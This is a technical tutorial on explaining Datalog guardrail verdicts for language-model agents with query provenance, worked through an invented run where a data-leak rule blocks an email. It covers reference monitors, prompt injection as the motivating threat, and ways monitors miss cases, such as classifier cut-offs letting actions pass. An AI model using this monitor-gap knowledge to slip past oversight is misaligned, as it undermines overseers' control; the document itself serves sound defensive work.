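# Explaining Why an Agent Guardrail Rule Fired, Using Query Provenance

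## Guardrail rules over an agent's record, and what it takes to explain one

Query provenance describes which records produced the result of a database query, and by what steps. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) traces the need for it to data that people copy, move and combine without central control. Anyone who relies on a result computed from such data needs a way to judge whether to trust it.

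A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, for instance to read files, fetch web pages or send email. A guardrail is a check outside the model that flags or blocks what the agent does. Developers write some guardrails as rules in Datalog, a logic-based query language from the 1980s, and a program evaluates those rules over a record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The decision to block an email is then the result of a query, and query provenance can identify the recorded facts that led to it.

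### From a run to a set of facts

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe one such guardrail in detail in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*. Their system, FORGE (first circulated as PCAS), is a reference monitor, a component that every sensitive action must pass through before it takes effect. They put the check outside the model because a model can misread or ignore a policy in its prompt. An attacker can also plant text in a web page or file that the model then treats as an instruction (prompt injection).

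FORGE adds code to the agent's software wherever that software calls the model or runs a tool. The added code records each event (a message, tool call or tool result) and the earlier events that contributed to it. It also holds each proposed action until the monitor returns a verdict.

The record is an event graph, with an edge from each event to every later event that may depend on it. FORGE cannot see which parts of its context a model used, so when the model writes a message, FORGE adds an edge to that message from everything in the history that the model received. A tool result gets an edge from the message that started the call. Some of these edges will be spurious. Palumbo and colleagues accept them because an extra edge can at worst cause too much blocking, while a missing edge would hide part of the run from the policy.

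The monitor passes this record to the rule engine as base facts. A fact is a predicate, the name of a property or relation, applied to particular items. For example, SensitiveInput(r3) means that event r3 brought in sensitive data, and DependsOn(m4, r3) means that r3 may have influenced event m4. Other facts describe the proposed action and the authenticated user the agent is acting for. Whoever writes the policy decides how to assign labels such as "untrusted"; one of FORGE's policies does so based on a file's path.

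A base fact is either present or absent, which can be a poor fit when the fact comes from a classifier's score. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives the example of two messages that a classifier scores at 0.45 and 0.25 for mentioning a protected company. With a cut-off of 0.50, neither message yields a fact, so the monitor allows the action, even though the probability that at least one of them mentions the company could be as high as 0.70. An explanation built on base facts takes these cut-off decisions as given.

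### A small run to work with

The following run is invented, and short enough to check by hand. A main agent hands some web research to a browsing sub-agent. The sub-agent reads web page r1 and follows a link on it to page r2. In parallel, the main agent reads an internal file, r3. The main agent then writes message m4, which draws on both pages and the file, and proposes action a5, an email to an outside address. The event graph is:

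```
r1 ---> r2        r1 ---> m4
r2 ---> m4        r3 ---> m4
m4 ---> a5
```

Nine base facts describe it. In a DependsOn fact the later event comes first, so each one runs against the arrow in the graph.

| Label | Base fact | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x | ExternalSend(a5) | a5 sends something to an outside address |
| u1 | UntrustedInput(r1) | page r1 is untrusted |
| u2 | UntrustedInput(r2) | page r2 is untrusted |
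| s | SensitiveInput(r3) | file r3 is sensitive |
| d1 | DependsOn(a5, m4) | the email may depend on the message |
| d2 | DependsOn(m4, r1) | the message may depend on page r1 |
| d3 | DependsOn(m4, r2) | the message may depend on page r2 |
| d4 | DependsOn(m4, r3) | the message may depend on the file |
| d5 | DependsOn(r2, r1) | the agent reached r2 through r1 |

For brevity, the run leaves out the other tool-call events, the user's request, and the sub-agent's own messages. A full record would replace d5 with a chain of edges from r1 through the sub-agent's next message and its tool call to r2.

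The event graph holds information that a plain log lacks. Suppose the log happens to list r3 straight after r2. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026), a study of security exposure in long agent runs, uses the term "sequence graph" for a graph that joins each event only to the next one in time. Such a graph would join r2 to r3, so a rule that spreads suspicion along the edges would mark the company's own file as tainted by an unrelated web page. The event graph has no edge between r2 and r3, because neither agent used one to obtain the other. The email in this run is suspect either way, but if the main agent had sent a second email based on r3 alone, the rule would have wrongly marked that one as suspect too when applied to the sequence graph.

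There is more than one way to choose which edges to draw. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* adds edges to the bare sequence where the software can look up a connection, for example when a tool returns a transaction number and a later call contains the same number. FORGE is much more inclusive and links a message to the model's whole history. The choice affects every later explanation, which can only use edges in the record.

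### Reading the rules

FORGE's running example is a policy against leaking data. It forbids the agent from sending a message to an outside recipient if the message contains sensitive data and untrusted input has influenced it. The policy takes five rules in Datalog.

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).

HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).

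Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The part to the left of the sign is the head of the rule, and the part to the right is its body. The letters e, f and a are variables. Each can stand for any event in the record, but a letter stands for the same event throughout a rule. The last rule means that the monitor must deny action a if a is an external send, is tainted and contains a secret. Two rules with the same head are alternatives, so an event is tainted if either Tainted rule applies to it.

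Datalog separates supplied facts from inferred ones. *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (Calautti, Milani and Pieris, 2026) gives the standard definitions, under which a predicate is extensional if it never appears in the head of a rule and intensional if it does. UntrustedInput, SensitiveInput, DependsOn and ExternalSend are extensional here, and their facts come from the record. Tainted, HasSecret and Deny are intensional, and their facts, called derived facts, can come only from the rules. Every variable in a rule's head must also occur in its body, so a rule cannot derive anything about an event that is not in the record.

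The second Tainted rule is recursive because the predicate Tainted appears on both sides. This lets a one-line rule follow a chain of any length. Without recursion, the policy writer would need one rule for an email that depends directly on an untrusted page, another for an email that depends on a message that depends on the page, and so on. An agent's run can be hundreds of events long, so a fixed limit would leave a gap for an attacker. Palumbo and colleagues give the need for recursion as a reason for not using some existing policy languages. Amazon's Cedar does not traverse graphs, and Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent, has a built-in reachability test but no user-defined recursive predicates. Reachability would be enough for plain taint, but user-defined recursion becomes necessary when the rule has further conditions, for instance that taint should stop at an event where a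 trusted tool has cleaned the text.

Recursive rules in Datalog always finish running, which matters because every action has to wait for the check. The rules can only add facts about events already in the record. The example has five events and three derived predicates that each apply to a single event, so the engine can derive at most fifteen facts, and it stops when it finds no more to add.

### Deriving the verdict

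One simple way to evaluate the rules is in rounds. In each round, the engine applies every rule to the facts it has so far and adds any new facts that follow.

| Round | New fact | What it follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tainted(r1) | u1 |
| 1 | Tainted(r2) | u2 |
| 1 | HasSecret(r3) | s |
| 2 | Tainted(m4) | d2 with Tainted(r1), or d3 with Tainted(r2) |
| 2 | HasSecret(m4) | d4 with HasSecret(r3) |
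| 3 | Tainted(a5) | d1 with Tainted(m4) |
| 3 | HasSecret(a5) | d1 with HasSecret(m4) |
| 4 | Deny(a5) | x with Tainted(a5) and HasSecret(a5) |

A fifth round yields nothing new. The engine has derived eight of the fifteen possible facts, and Deny(a5), the verdict, is among them.

The derivation is not unique, because Tainted(m4) follows from either web page. Page r2 is itself tainted in two ways, by its own label u2 and, in the second round, by its connection to r1 through d5. The verdict is the same either way, since the engine has to derive Deny(a5) only once and doesn't have to record how. This saves work in enforcement but makes the verdict harder to explain, because the final set of facts contains the verdict without the reasons for it.

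FORGE does this evaluation before the email is sent. The monitor intercepts the call and waits until the engine has received every recorded event that the call may depend on, so that no relevant fact is missed because of a slow update. It then gathers the facts about the action, the user and the graph, and runs the rules. If they yield Deny(a5), the monitor blocks the email and returns a message to the agent, even if they also yield Allow(a5). If they yield only Allow(a5), the email goes out, and if they yield neither, a default applies. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe the same cycle of intercepting a call, evaluating it and then either committing or discarding it.

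An action that the rules deny is guaranteed not to execute, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts match what happened. An explanation of the verdict also depends on the recorded facts being accurate. If the label u1 is wrong, a correct account of why the rule fired will still cite u1.

### Two things called provenance

In agent security, "provenance" often means the origin of content, such as the web page, file or user message a piece of text came from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) presents a system for keeping agents close to known legitimate behaviour. Its "provenance graph" consists of tool calls and pointers from each argument of a call to its source. In the example run, the dependency edges record this kind of provenance for the email and what went into it.

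Query provenance records which base facts and rule applications produced the verdict Deny(a5). Tracking where content came from produces the edges d1 to d5, which are part of the input to the query whose result needs explaining. Query provenance can therefore show that the verdict used d2, but it cannot show whether page r1 actually shaped the message.

*A survey on provenance* (Herschel, Diestelkämper and Ben Lahmar) distinguishes workflow provenance from data provenance. Workflow provenance describes data passing through a graph of modules that may perform any function. Data provenance follows individual data items through operations with a precisely defined meaning, such as those of a query language. The distinction helps explain why the edges in an agent's record are less reliable than derivations from the guardrail rules. An agent's run resembles a workflow, and the language model is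 a module that nobody can readily see into, so the edges around it are estimates. The five rules have an exact meaning, so we can calculate which of the nine base facts can produce Deny(a5).

### What an explanation should answer

The simplest explanation is the rule's name, or a sentence its author attached to it. *Policy Walkthrough*, an online demonstration that translates an airline's booking policy into Datalog, pairs each denial rule with a fixed message, such as "Look up reservation details first". FORGE's feedback to the agent for the data-leak policy is likewise a standard text about sensitive data and untrusted input. Such texts are useful for debugging. FORGE's airline policy has several dozen rules, and a developer can see from the text where to look when one of them causes a refusal.

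But the text is the same for every action that the rule blocks. In the example, the user would not know which web page was untrusted or which file was sensitive, and a developer who suspected a wrong label would not know which one to check. These details are missing because the rule uses variables. Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that one variable in a similar rule can match any past message, so a single line of Datalog amounts to a long "or" over the whole conversation. The rule's name does not identify which branch of that "or" was true.

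At the other extreme, the monitor could return everything a5 may depend on. In the example, that is just r1, r2, r3 and m4, which is easy to read. In a real run it could be nearly the entire history, because each message from the model depends on all the messages before it in its context. The list would include the user's greeting and every harmless search result, without marking the few events that brought in the taint and the secret. Herschel and colleagues warn that provenance can grow so large that it overwhelms the people it was meant to help. Calautti and colleagues have a related worry that, even when each explanation is short, a query result may have a huge number of them, many differing only slightly, and a user gains little from seeing them all.

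A useful explanation lies between these extremes, and its contents depend on the question. Someone may ask which records were enough to produce the verdict. Cheney and colleagues use "witness" for a set of input records that is enough to guarantee a given result. In the example, x, u1, s, d1, d2 and d4 form a witness. They point to page r1, file r3, message m4 and the email itself, but not to page r2.

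Someone may instead ask what was missing. The five rules above fire only on things that are present, but other policies block an action because an approval or a security scan has not taken place, so no recorded event explains the block. *PUG* (2018) describes a database system that handles both kinds of question in the same way, by showing how the rules derived a result or failed to derive it.

The person may instead want to know what would change the verdict. Database researchers have long studied a version of this as the view deletion problem, which asks which input records to remove to eliminate an unwanted result. The answer can differ from the list of facts that sufficed. Fact u1 belongs to the sufficient set just given, but the monitor would still have blocked the email if the policy had classed page r1 as trusted, because r2 has its own untrusted label. Removing the label s from file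 r3 would have prevented the denial, because every derivation of HasSecret(a5) starts from that label.

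## Why-provenance: the sets of facts that suffice for the verdict

The facts x, u1, s, d1, d2 and d4 are enough to derive Deny(a5), but so are other combinations of the nine base facts. An explanation can merge these combinations into one list, called lineage, or keep them as separate sets, called why-provenance. Database researchers began with lineage and then moved to why-provenance.

### Lineage

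Cui, Widom and Wiener defined lineage in 2000 and built it into a data warehouse system to trace a row of a query result back to the records behind it. Their definition, as Cheney and colleagues paraphrase it, starts with a query that has a single operation, such as joining two tables. The lineage of a result row is the largest choice of subsets, one from each input table, that meets two conditions. The operation must produce only that row when applied to those subsets. It must also still produce something when any one record in a subset replaces that whole subset. For a query with several operations, the tracing goes back one operation at a time and collects everything it reaches.

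The counterpart in Datalog is the set of base facts that occur in at least one derivation of the result. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues, 2022) calls these facts "usable" and relates them to lineage.

Every derivation of Deny(a5) uses x, s, d1 and d4. The routes for the taint add d2 and u1 from page r1, d3 and u2 from page r2, and d5 from the link between the pages, so the lineage contains all nine facts.

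The lineage covers the whole record only because the run is so small. If m4 had also drawn on a trusted page with nothing sensitive in it, the event graph would have an edge from that page to m4, so the page would be among the events that a5 may depend on. But no derivation of Deny(a5) could use that edge, so the lineage would leave it out.

Lineage is a single list of facts, so it does not show which combinations of them suffice for the verdict. The verdict's lineage contains both u1 and u2, and a reader could easily conclude that both pages had to be untrusted for the rule to fire. Cheney and colleagues give an example from a travel database, where a query for agencies that offer boat tours returns an agency with two such tours. The agency's own record and either tour would be enough to produce this result, but the lineage lists all three records without showing that only one tour was needed.

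### Witnesses

Buneman, Khanna and Tan, in *Why and Where* (2001), replaced the single list with a collection of sets, each of which is a complete reason for the result. So far, "witness" has meant any set of facts sufficient to derive the result. The nine base facts have 512 subsets, and 15 of these, including the entire record, are each enough to derive Deny(a5). Each of the 15 contains x, s, d1 and d4, plus enough of the other five facts to taint m4.

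Most of these sets contain unnecessary facts. Ten more facts about an unrelated email would multiply the 15 sets by 1,024, because each new fact could be in or out of a set. Buneman, Khanna and Tan therefore restricted why-provenance to the sets that correspond to an actual derivation. From here on, "witness" has this narrower meaning.

We can build witnesses from the base facts in the same order as the derivation. If a fact can be derived in several ways, we keep the witnesses from all of them. If a rule needs several facts together, we merge one witness for each fact into a single set, and do this for every combination of witnesses.

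| Derived fact | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Tainted(r1) | {u1} |
| Tainted(r2) | {u2}, {d5, u1} |
| Tainted(m4) | {d2, u1}, {d3, u2}, {d3, d5, u1} |
| Tainted(a5) | {d1, d2, u1}, {d1, d3, u2}, {d1, d3, d5, u1} |
| HasSecret(r3) | {s} |
| HasSecret(m4) | {d4, s} |
| HasSecret(a5) | {d1, d4, s} |
| Deny(a5) | {x, s, d1, d4, d2, u1}, {x, s, d1, d4, d3, u2}, {x, s, d1, d4, d3, d5, u1} |

All witnesses of the verdict contain the same facts about the secret and differ only in how the taint reached m4. It can come directly from r1, directly from r2, or from r1 through r2. The third route gives the only witness with seven facts. That witness does not contain u2, so it would still be a valid reason to block the email even if the policy classed r2 as trusted.

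These witnesses are subset-minimal, so none contains another, and removing any fact from one leaves a set that no longer yields the verdict. Their union is the lineage, but the lineage alone is not enough to reconstruct them.

The three witnesses also determine all 15 sufficient sets, because a set is sufficient exactly when it contains a witness. Cheney and colleagues prove this for queries without recursion. It also holds for the recursive rules here, because running them on a sufficient set produces a derivation that uses only facts from that set. This makes "what if" questions quick to answer. For example, the monitor would still have blocked the email without d3, because the witness that gets the taint directly from r1 doesn't include d3.

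### Proof trees

The usual definition of why-provenance for Datalog uses proof trees. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (Calautti, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) defines a proof tree as a finite tree with the derived fact at the root and base facts at the leaves. Every fact above the leaves must follow from the facts directly below it by one rule application. The facts at the leaves form the tree's support, and the why-provenance of a fact is the collection of supports of all its proof trees.

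This is the proof tree of Deny(a5) that gets the taint straight from r1:

```
Deny(a5)
|-- x: ExternalSend(a5)
|-- Tainted(a5)
|   |-- d1: DependsOn(a5, m4)
|   `-- Tainted(m4)
|       |-- d2: DependsOn(m4, r1)
|       `-- Tainted(r1)
|           `-- u1: UntrustedInput(r1)
`-- HasSecret(a5)
    |-- d1: DependsOn(a5, m4)
    `-- HasSecret(m4)
        |-- d4: DependsOn(m4, r3)
        `-- HasSecret(r3)
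            `-- s: SensitiveInput(r3)
```

The tree has seven leaves but its support has only six facts, because d1 occurs twice, once for carrying the taint into the email and once for carrying the secret. A witness is a set, so it doesn't record the repetition, whereas the polynomials used for how-provenance do. A witness also omits the order in which the rules applied, which the tree shows.

The verdict has three proof trees in this run, one for each witness. In general, the number of proof trees can differ from the number of witnesses, and with recursive rules a fact can have infinitely many proof trees.

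### Proofs in which a fact supports itself

Guardrail policies may depend on which agents have authority to act. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) lists delegation among the policies that FORGE's rules can express. Suppose an agent is trusted if an administrator has named it as a root of trust or a trusted agent has delegated to it.

```
Trusted(a) :- Root(a).
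Trusted(b) :- Delegates(a, b), Trusted(a).
```

Now take two agents, A and B, that delegate to each other. The base facts are Root(A), labelled r, Delegates(A, B), labelled p, and Delegates(B, A), labelled q. The obvious reason why A is trusted is r. But the definition of a proof tree also allows this:

```
Trusted(A)
|-- q: Delegates(B, A)
`-- Trusted(B)
    |-- p: Delegates(A, B)
    `-- Trusted(A)
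        `-- r: Root(A)
```

Here A is trusted because B delegated to it, and B is trusted because A delegated to it. Every step applies a rule correctly and every leaf is a real fact, so the why-provenance of Trusted(A) consists of {r} and {p, q, r}. There are infinitely many proof trees, because a proof can go round the loop any number of times before it stops at r, but further rounds add no new facts, so there are still only two witnesses.

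The set {p, q, r} is sufficient, but it is a poor explanation. An auditor who saw it might think A got some of its authority from B and try to remove that authority by revoking q. This would change nothing, since A would still be trusted because of r.

The effect can be worse in larger examples. Calautti and colleagues give a program with five facts in which one result needs only two of them. A proof that goes round a loop also uses the other three, so the entire database counts as a witness too.

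The taint and secret rules cannot produce such loops, because each recursive step follows a dependency edge back to an earlier event. Delegation and role rules can produce them even when the event graph is acyclic, because their facts describe standing relationships between agents, users or groups, which can be circular. A policy writer who tracks taint per agent instead of per event can also introduce loops into the taint rules. If A sends B a message and B replies, the events are ordered in time, but "B is tainted because of A" and "A is tainted because of B" form a loop.

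### Narrower classes of proof tree

One remedy is to accept only non-recursive proof trees, in which no fact appears below another occurrence of itself. This removes the looped proof and leaves {r} as the only witness for Trusted(A). It also makes the number of proof trees finite, because no branch can be longer than the number of facts the rules can derive. Deny(a5) keeps all its witnesses because none of its proofs has a loop.

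No genuine reason disappears this way, because in a proof with a loop we can always cut out the part between the two occurrences of the repeated fact and join the ends. The shorter proof uses the same base facts or fewer. Bourgaux and colleagues compared six ways of defining provenance for Datalog against a list of desirable properties, and only the one based on non-recursive trees had them all. However, it does not match any of the standard evaluation methods they considered, so an engine does not produce it as a by-product of running the rules.

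A minimal-depth proof tree has the shortest possible longest branch for the fact at its root. *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (2019) aims to find such a tree, which gives a developer a short proof to read. Keeping only minimal-depth trees can remove genuine reasons. The proofs that take the taint directly from r1 or r2 are four steps deep, but the proof from r1 through r2 is five steps deep, so its seven-fact witness is excluded.

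That loss matters to someone who wants to know what would have unblocked the email. Suppose a developer concludes that the label u2 and the edge d2 are both mistakes. The monitor would still have blocked the email without them, because the taint could still travel from r1 to r2 and on to m4. But the developer would infer the opposite from the minimal-depth account, since every witness it keeps contains u2 or d2. Bourgaux and colleagues show with a smaller example that minimal-depth provenance gives wrong answers about deletions in general.

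Palumbo and colleagues chose Soufflé, an existing Datalog engine, to evaluate FORGE's rules. Bourgaux and colleagues cite Soufflé as an engine that stores only minimal-depth trees, so an explanation built from those trees could omit a route such as the one through both pages.

Requiring minimal depth does not always remove loops either. For example, a rule might require both Tainted(a5) and Trusted(A). The shortest proof of Tainted(a5) is three steps deep, and so is the looped proof of Trusted(A). Using the looped proof therefore doesn't make the whole tree deeper, and the tree still has minimal depth. Bourgaux and colleagues describe a stricter version in which every subtree must also have minimal depth. This removes the loop but still leaves out the seven-fact witness of Deny(a5).

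Calautti and colleagues also point out that even a non-recursive, minimal-depth proof tree can derive the same fact in two different ways. Suppose a rule fires when an email's body and attachment are both tainted, and in one case both came from m4. The proof tree then contains Tainted(m4) twice, and it could trace the taint to r1 under one occurrence and to r2 under the other. The resulting witness would include the labels of both pages, although either page alone would be enough.

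They therefore propose unambiguous proof trees, in which every occurrence of a fact must have the same proof below it. This excludes a proof that traces the body to r1 and the attachment to r2, leaving a separate witness for each route. The condition also prevents a fact from supporting itself, because a finite tree cannot be identical to a smaller part of itself. The three proof trees of Deny(a5) are all unambiguous, so this class keeps the seven-fact witness that requiring minimal depth removes.

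Unambiguous trees look like the best of these classes for explaining a guardrail verdict. They exclude proofs that derive a fact from itself or derive the same fact in different ways, and they keep every subset-minimal witness. Suppose we run the rules on such a witness alone and record the first derivation of each derived fact. Using that derivation wherever the fact occurs gives an unambiguous proof of the verdict. The leaves of this proof must be the whole witness, because no smaller subset of it suffices for the verdict.

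### What happens when someone rewrites a rule

Buneman, Khanna and Tan call their approach "syntactic", and the description fits, because why-provenance depends on how the rules are written as well as on what they derive. Cheney and colleagues demonstrate this with a pair of equivalent queries, and the same thing can happen in a guardrail policy. Here are an old and a new version of a rule that marks a message as exposed if it depends directly on an untrusted input:

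```
Exposed(m) :- DependsOn(m, f), UntrustedInput(f).

Exposed(m) :- DependsOn(m, f), UntrustedInput(f), DependsOn(m, g).
```

The extra condition in the new version might be left over from a check that the message has any inputs. It doesn't change which messages are marked as exposed in any record, because g can be the same event as f. But the two versions have different witnesses for Exposed(m4).

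| Version | Witnesses of Exposed(m4) |
|---|---|
| Old | {d2, u1}, {d3, u2} |
| New | {d2, u1}, {d3, u2}, {d2, d3, u1}, {d2, d3, u2}, {d2, d4, u1}, {d3, d4, u2} |

Two of the new witnesses contain d4, the edge from the company's own file r3. The file is not untrusted and has nothing to do with the message being exposed. It appears only because any input, including this file, satisfies the extra condition. A monitor that returned the first witness it found could now cite this file to a user as part of the reason for the verdict.

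Restricting the proof trees does not help, because each of these witnesses comes from a tree with a single rule application, which is non-recursive, minimal-depth and unambiguous. Lineage changes too, since it now includes d4. Cui, Widom and Wiener showed that lineage stays the same under rewriting for a class of simple queries that use each table only once. The new rule falls outside that class because it uses DependsOn twice, and a policy that follows chains of dependencies usually has to use it many times.

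The rewriting does not change the collection of subset-minimal witnesses, because each of the four added sets contains {d2, u1} or {d3, u2}. The University of Washington's *Data Provenance* (2013), a set of lecture slides, compares the definitions on a query result that depends on two rows, Y and Z. The lineage is {Y, Z}, the witnesses are {Y} and {Y, Z}, and the only minimal witness is {Y}. Row Z takes part in one derivation, but that derivation also uses Y, which is sufficient without Z.

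Cheney and colleagues prove that rewriting a non-recursive query into an equivalent one doesn't change its minimal witnesses. Bourgaux and colleagues obtain the corresponding result for recursive Datalog, provided that the provenance covers all proof trees or all non-recursive ones. These results hold because equivalent policies derive the same verdict from every set of facts. The same sets therefore suffice under both policies, and so the minimal ones, which contain no smaller sufficient set, are also the same. The argument requires rules without "not", since under a rule with "not" an additional fact can cancel a verdict.

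Minimal-depth trees lack this stability. Suppose a rule fires on either of two conditions, and a developer moves one into a helper rule for readability. Proofs that use the helper are now one step deeper, so an explanation limited to minimal-depth trees may no longer include that condition, even though the policy still blocks the same actions.

A team that refactors its policy should therefore expect the raw witnesses to change, even when the refactoring introduces no bug. Some rewrites don't affect them. For instance, replacing the recursive Tainted rule with a separate rule for reachability would leave Deny(a5) with the same three witnesses. But a test that compares stored explanations word for word will fail on harmless changes such as the extra condition above.

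Comparing the subset-minimal witnesses is a better test, and it also checks more than comparing verdicts does. If the old and new policies give the same minimal witnesses for Deny(a5), they give the same verdict on a5 for the example record and for every smaller record made from its facts. One recorded run therefore covers 512 cases instead of one.

The guarantee requires the two policies to agree on every possible set of facts, including sets that no real run would produce. Suppose every external send in a company's system is also a tool call, and a developer adds a condition to the Deny rule that the action must be a tool call. Verdicts on real runs stay the same, but every minimal witness grows by one fact because it must now include the ToolCall fact. A difference in the minimal witnesses may therefore come from a dependence on how the system records events, and the team has to decide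 whether that dependence is acceptable.

The minimal witnesses, which do not change with the wording of the policy, are usually better for users and auditors. The developer who maintains the rules may still want to see the raw witnesses. Including d4 in an explanation of untrusted input would confuse a user, but it would help a developer find the redundant condition.

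## How-provenance and semirings: one calculation for many kinds of explanation

The proof tree of Deny(a5) uses the edge d1 twice, but each witness lists it only once, and the witnesses don't show how many proofs correspond to each of them. How-provenance keeps this information by writing the provenance as an algebraic expression instead of a collection of sets. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen proposed it in *Provenance Semirings* (2007) after noticing that four areas of database research used almost the same calculation. Incomplete databases attach a true-or-false condition to each row, probabilistic databases attach a random event, multisets attach a number of copies, and lineage attaches a set of source rows.

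In all four areas, one operation combines the annotations of rows that a query uses together, and another combines the annotations of alternative ways to reach the same result. Multisets use multiplication for the first and addition for the second. Lineage uses set union for both, so the lineage is the same whether the result needed both pages or either one was enough.

### The annotation rule

A commutative semiring is a set of values with two operations, written + and ·, and two special values, 0 and 1. The order and grouping of terms do not matter for either operation. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, multiplying by 0 gives 0, and a·(b + c) equals a·b + a·c. Subtraction and division are not required. The whole numbers form a commutative semiring, and so do the values true and false, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication.

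To annotate a Datalog result, we give each base fact a value from the semiring. The value of a proof tree is the product of the values at its leaves, so a fact that labels two leaves is multiplied in twice. The value of a derived fact is the sum of the values of all its proof trees. We can also calculate it one rule at a time, by multiplying the values of the facts in a rule's body and adding these products over all the ways to derive the head. A fact missing from the record has the value 0, so every proof that needs it adds 0 to the sum. We can give the value 1 to a fact that is present but not worth tracking.

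The laws follow from a list of standard identities for database queries, for example that the order of a join doesn't matter. Green and colleagues proved that these identities hold for annotated data exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring. A developer can therefore reorder the conditions in a guardrail rule, or the rules in a policy, without changing any annotation.

The list omits two familiar identities. The union or join of a table with itself need not have the same annotations as the original table, because these identities fail for multisets. So if a policy contains the same rule twice, the annotation counts that rule's proofs twice, and a condition written twice in a rule contributes two factors.

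### The expression for the blocked email

Suppose each base fact's value is its own label, and we do the calculation without deciding what the labels stand for. The result is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, called a provenance polynomial.

| Derived fact | Calculation | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Tainted(r1) | u1 | u1 |
| Tainted(r2) | u2 + d5·Tainted(r1) | u2 + d5·u1 |
| Tainted(m4) | d2·Tainted(r1) + d3·Tainted(r2) | d2·u1 + d3·u2 + d3·d5·u1 |
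| Tainted(a5) | d1·Tainted(m4) | d1·(d2·u1 + d3·u2 + d3·d5·u1) |
| HasSecret(r3) | s | s |
| HasSecret(m4) | d4·HasSecret(r3) | d4·s |
| HasSecret(a5) | d1·HasSecret(m4) | d1·d4·s |

The Deny rule multiplies x, Tainted(a5) and HasSecret(a5):

```
Deny(a5) = x·s·d1²·d4·(d2·u1 + d3·u2 + d3·d5·u1)
```

The three terms in the brackets correspond to the three proof trees, one for each route of the taint. The facts in front of the brackets appear in every proof, so removing any one of them would have prevented the denial. The exponent of d1 means every proof uses this edge twice.

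A reader who cares about the labels but not about the graph can set all five dependency edges to 1, which leaves a shorter expression:

```
Deny(a5) = 2·x·s·u1 + x·s·u2
```

The coefficient 2 appears because two of the proofs, which differ only in their edges, now look the same. There are still three proofs, two of which rely on the label of page r1 and one on the label of page r2.

We can also set a fact to 0, which has the same effect as deleting it from the record. If we set u1 to 0, the term with u2 remains, so the denial still holds. Setting s to 0 makes the whole polynomial 0, which removes the denial.

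Green and colleagues show what lineage misses with a query that returns two rows, both with source rows Y and Z as their lineage. The polynomials of the two results are 2Y² + YZ and 2Z² + YZ, so the query can produce the first from Y alone and the second from Z alone. If Z later turns out to be unreliable, the first result still stands but the second does not.

### Evaluating the polynomial in different semirings

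A homomorphism is a map from one semiring to another that preserves 0, 1, sums and products. Once we choose a value for each label, exactly one homomorphism on polynomials agrees with those values. It substitutes them for the labels and does the arithmetic. Green and colleagues proved that evaluating the polynomial this way gives the same answer as running the query on the values from the start. For example, with five copies of row Y and one of row Z, 2Y² + YZ equals 55, which is also the number of copies that the multiset calculation produces directly.

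A system can therefore compute the polynomial once and evaluate it later in any suitable semiring. *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) calls this "do it once and use it repeatedly". The following table shows the results of evaluating the polynomial for Deny(a5) in different semirings.

| Question | Addition and multiplication | Values of the base facts | Result for Deny(a5) |
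|---|---|---|---|
| Is the email denied? | or, and | all true | true |
| How many proofs are there? | ordinary + and × | all 1 | 3 |
| What are the witnesses? | pool the sets; merge them pairwise | each fact as a one-member set | the three witnesses found earlier |
| Which conditions are enough? | or, and, with absorption | each fact as a Boolean variable | x and s and d1 and d4 and ((d2 and u1) or (d3 and u2) or (d3 and d5 and u1)) |
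| What does the cheapest proof cost? | minimum, + | all cost 1 | 7 |
| How much confidence does the best proof deserve? | maximum, × | s = 0.8, u1 = 0.6, u2 = 0.9, all others 1 | 0.72 |

The absorption law, a + a·b = a, removes any alternative that requires everything another alternative requires, plus something more. Applying it leaves only the subset-minimal witnesses. Here it changes nothing, because the three witnesses are already subset-minimal.

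Gatterbauer (2024), in *Complexity of Query Evaluation*, teaches the same idea with a graph of five edges and a query for the nodes two steps from node 1. Node 3 has two routes and node 5 has one. Gatterbauer uses these routes to work out which nodes stay reachable if an edge fails, what security clearance each needs, and the shortest route, most reliable route and number of routes to each.

The minimum cost is 7, although the smallest witness has six facts, because the proof uses d1 twice and the cost counts each use. The two direct routes cost 7 each, and the route through both pages costs 8. The cost is the number of leaves in the proof, while the size of a witness is the number of different facts, so the two measures can rank proofs differently. For example, a proof that uses four facts once each costs 4, and one that uses three facts twice each costs 6 but has the smaller witness.

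No choice of costs would make this calculation find the smallest witness. When two parts of a proof come together, the size of the combined set depends on whether they share any facts, which cannot be determined from their two sizes alone. Green and colleagues' theorem also holds in the other direction. A map that is not a homomorphism will fail to agree with the query somewhere, so one cannot apply just any convenient summary at each step.

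Probability has the same problem. The confidence of 0.72 in the table is 0.8 × 0.9, for the proof that uses the labels of r3 and r2. It is not the probability that the verdict is correct. If the three labels are independent and the other facts are certain, that probability is 0.8 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.768, because either page's label would be enough. The gap could be much larger for the two messages in Solko-Breslin and colleagues' example, where the maximum is 0.45, below the cut-off of 0.50, but the combined probability could be as high as 0.70.

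The confidence calculation also lowers a proof's confidence each time it reuses an uncertain fact. If we were only 90 per cent sure of d1, the result would include 0.9 × 0.9, as if the two uses could fail separately. Tannen lists another semiring, with maximum and minimum as its operations, that avoids this by giving each proof the confidence of its least certain fact. For the labels in the table, it gives 0.8 whether our confidence in d1 is 1 or 0.9. To get an actual probability, Green and colleagues annotate facts with events instead of numbers. The calculation then produces a combined event, and a separate step computes its probability.

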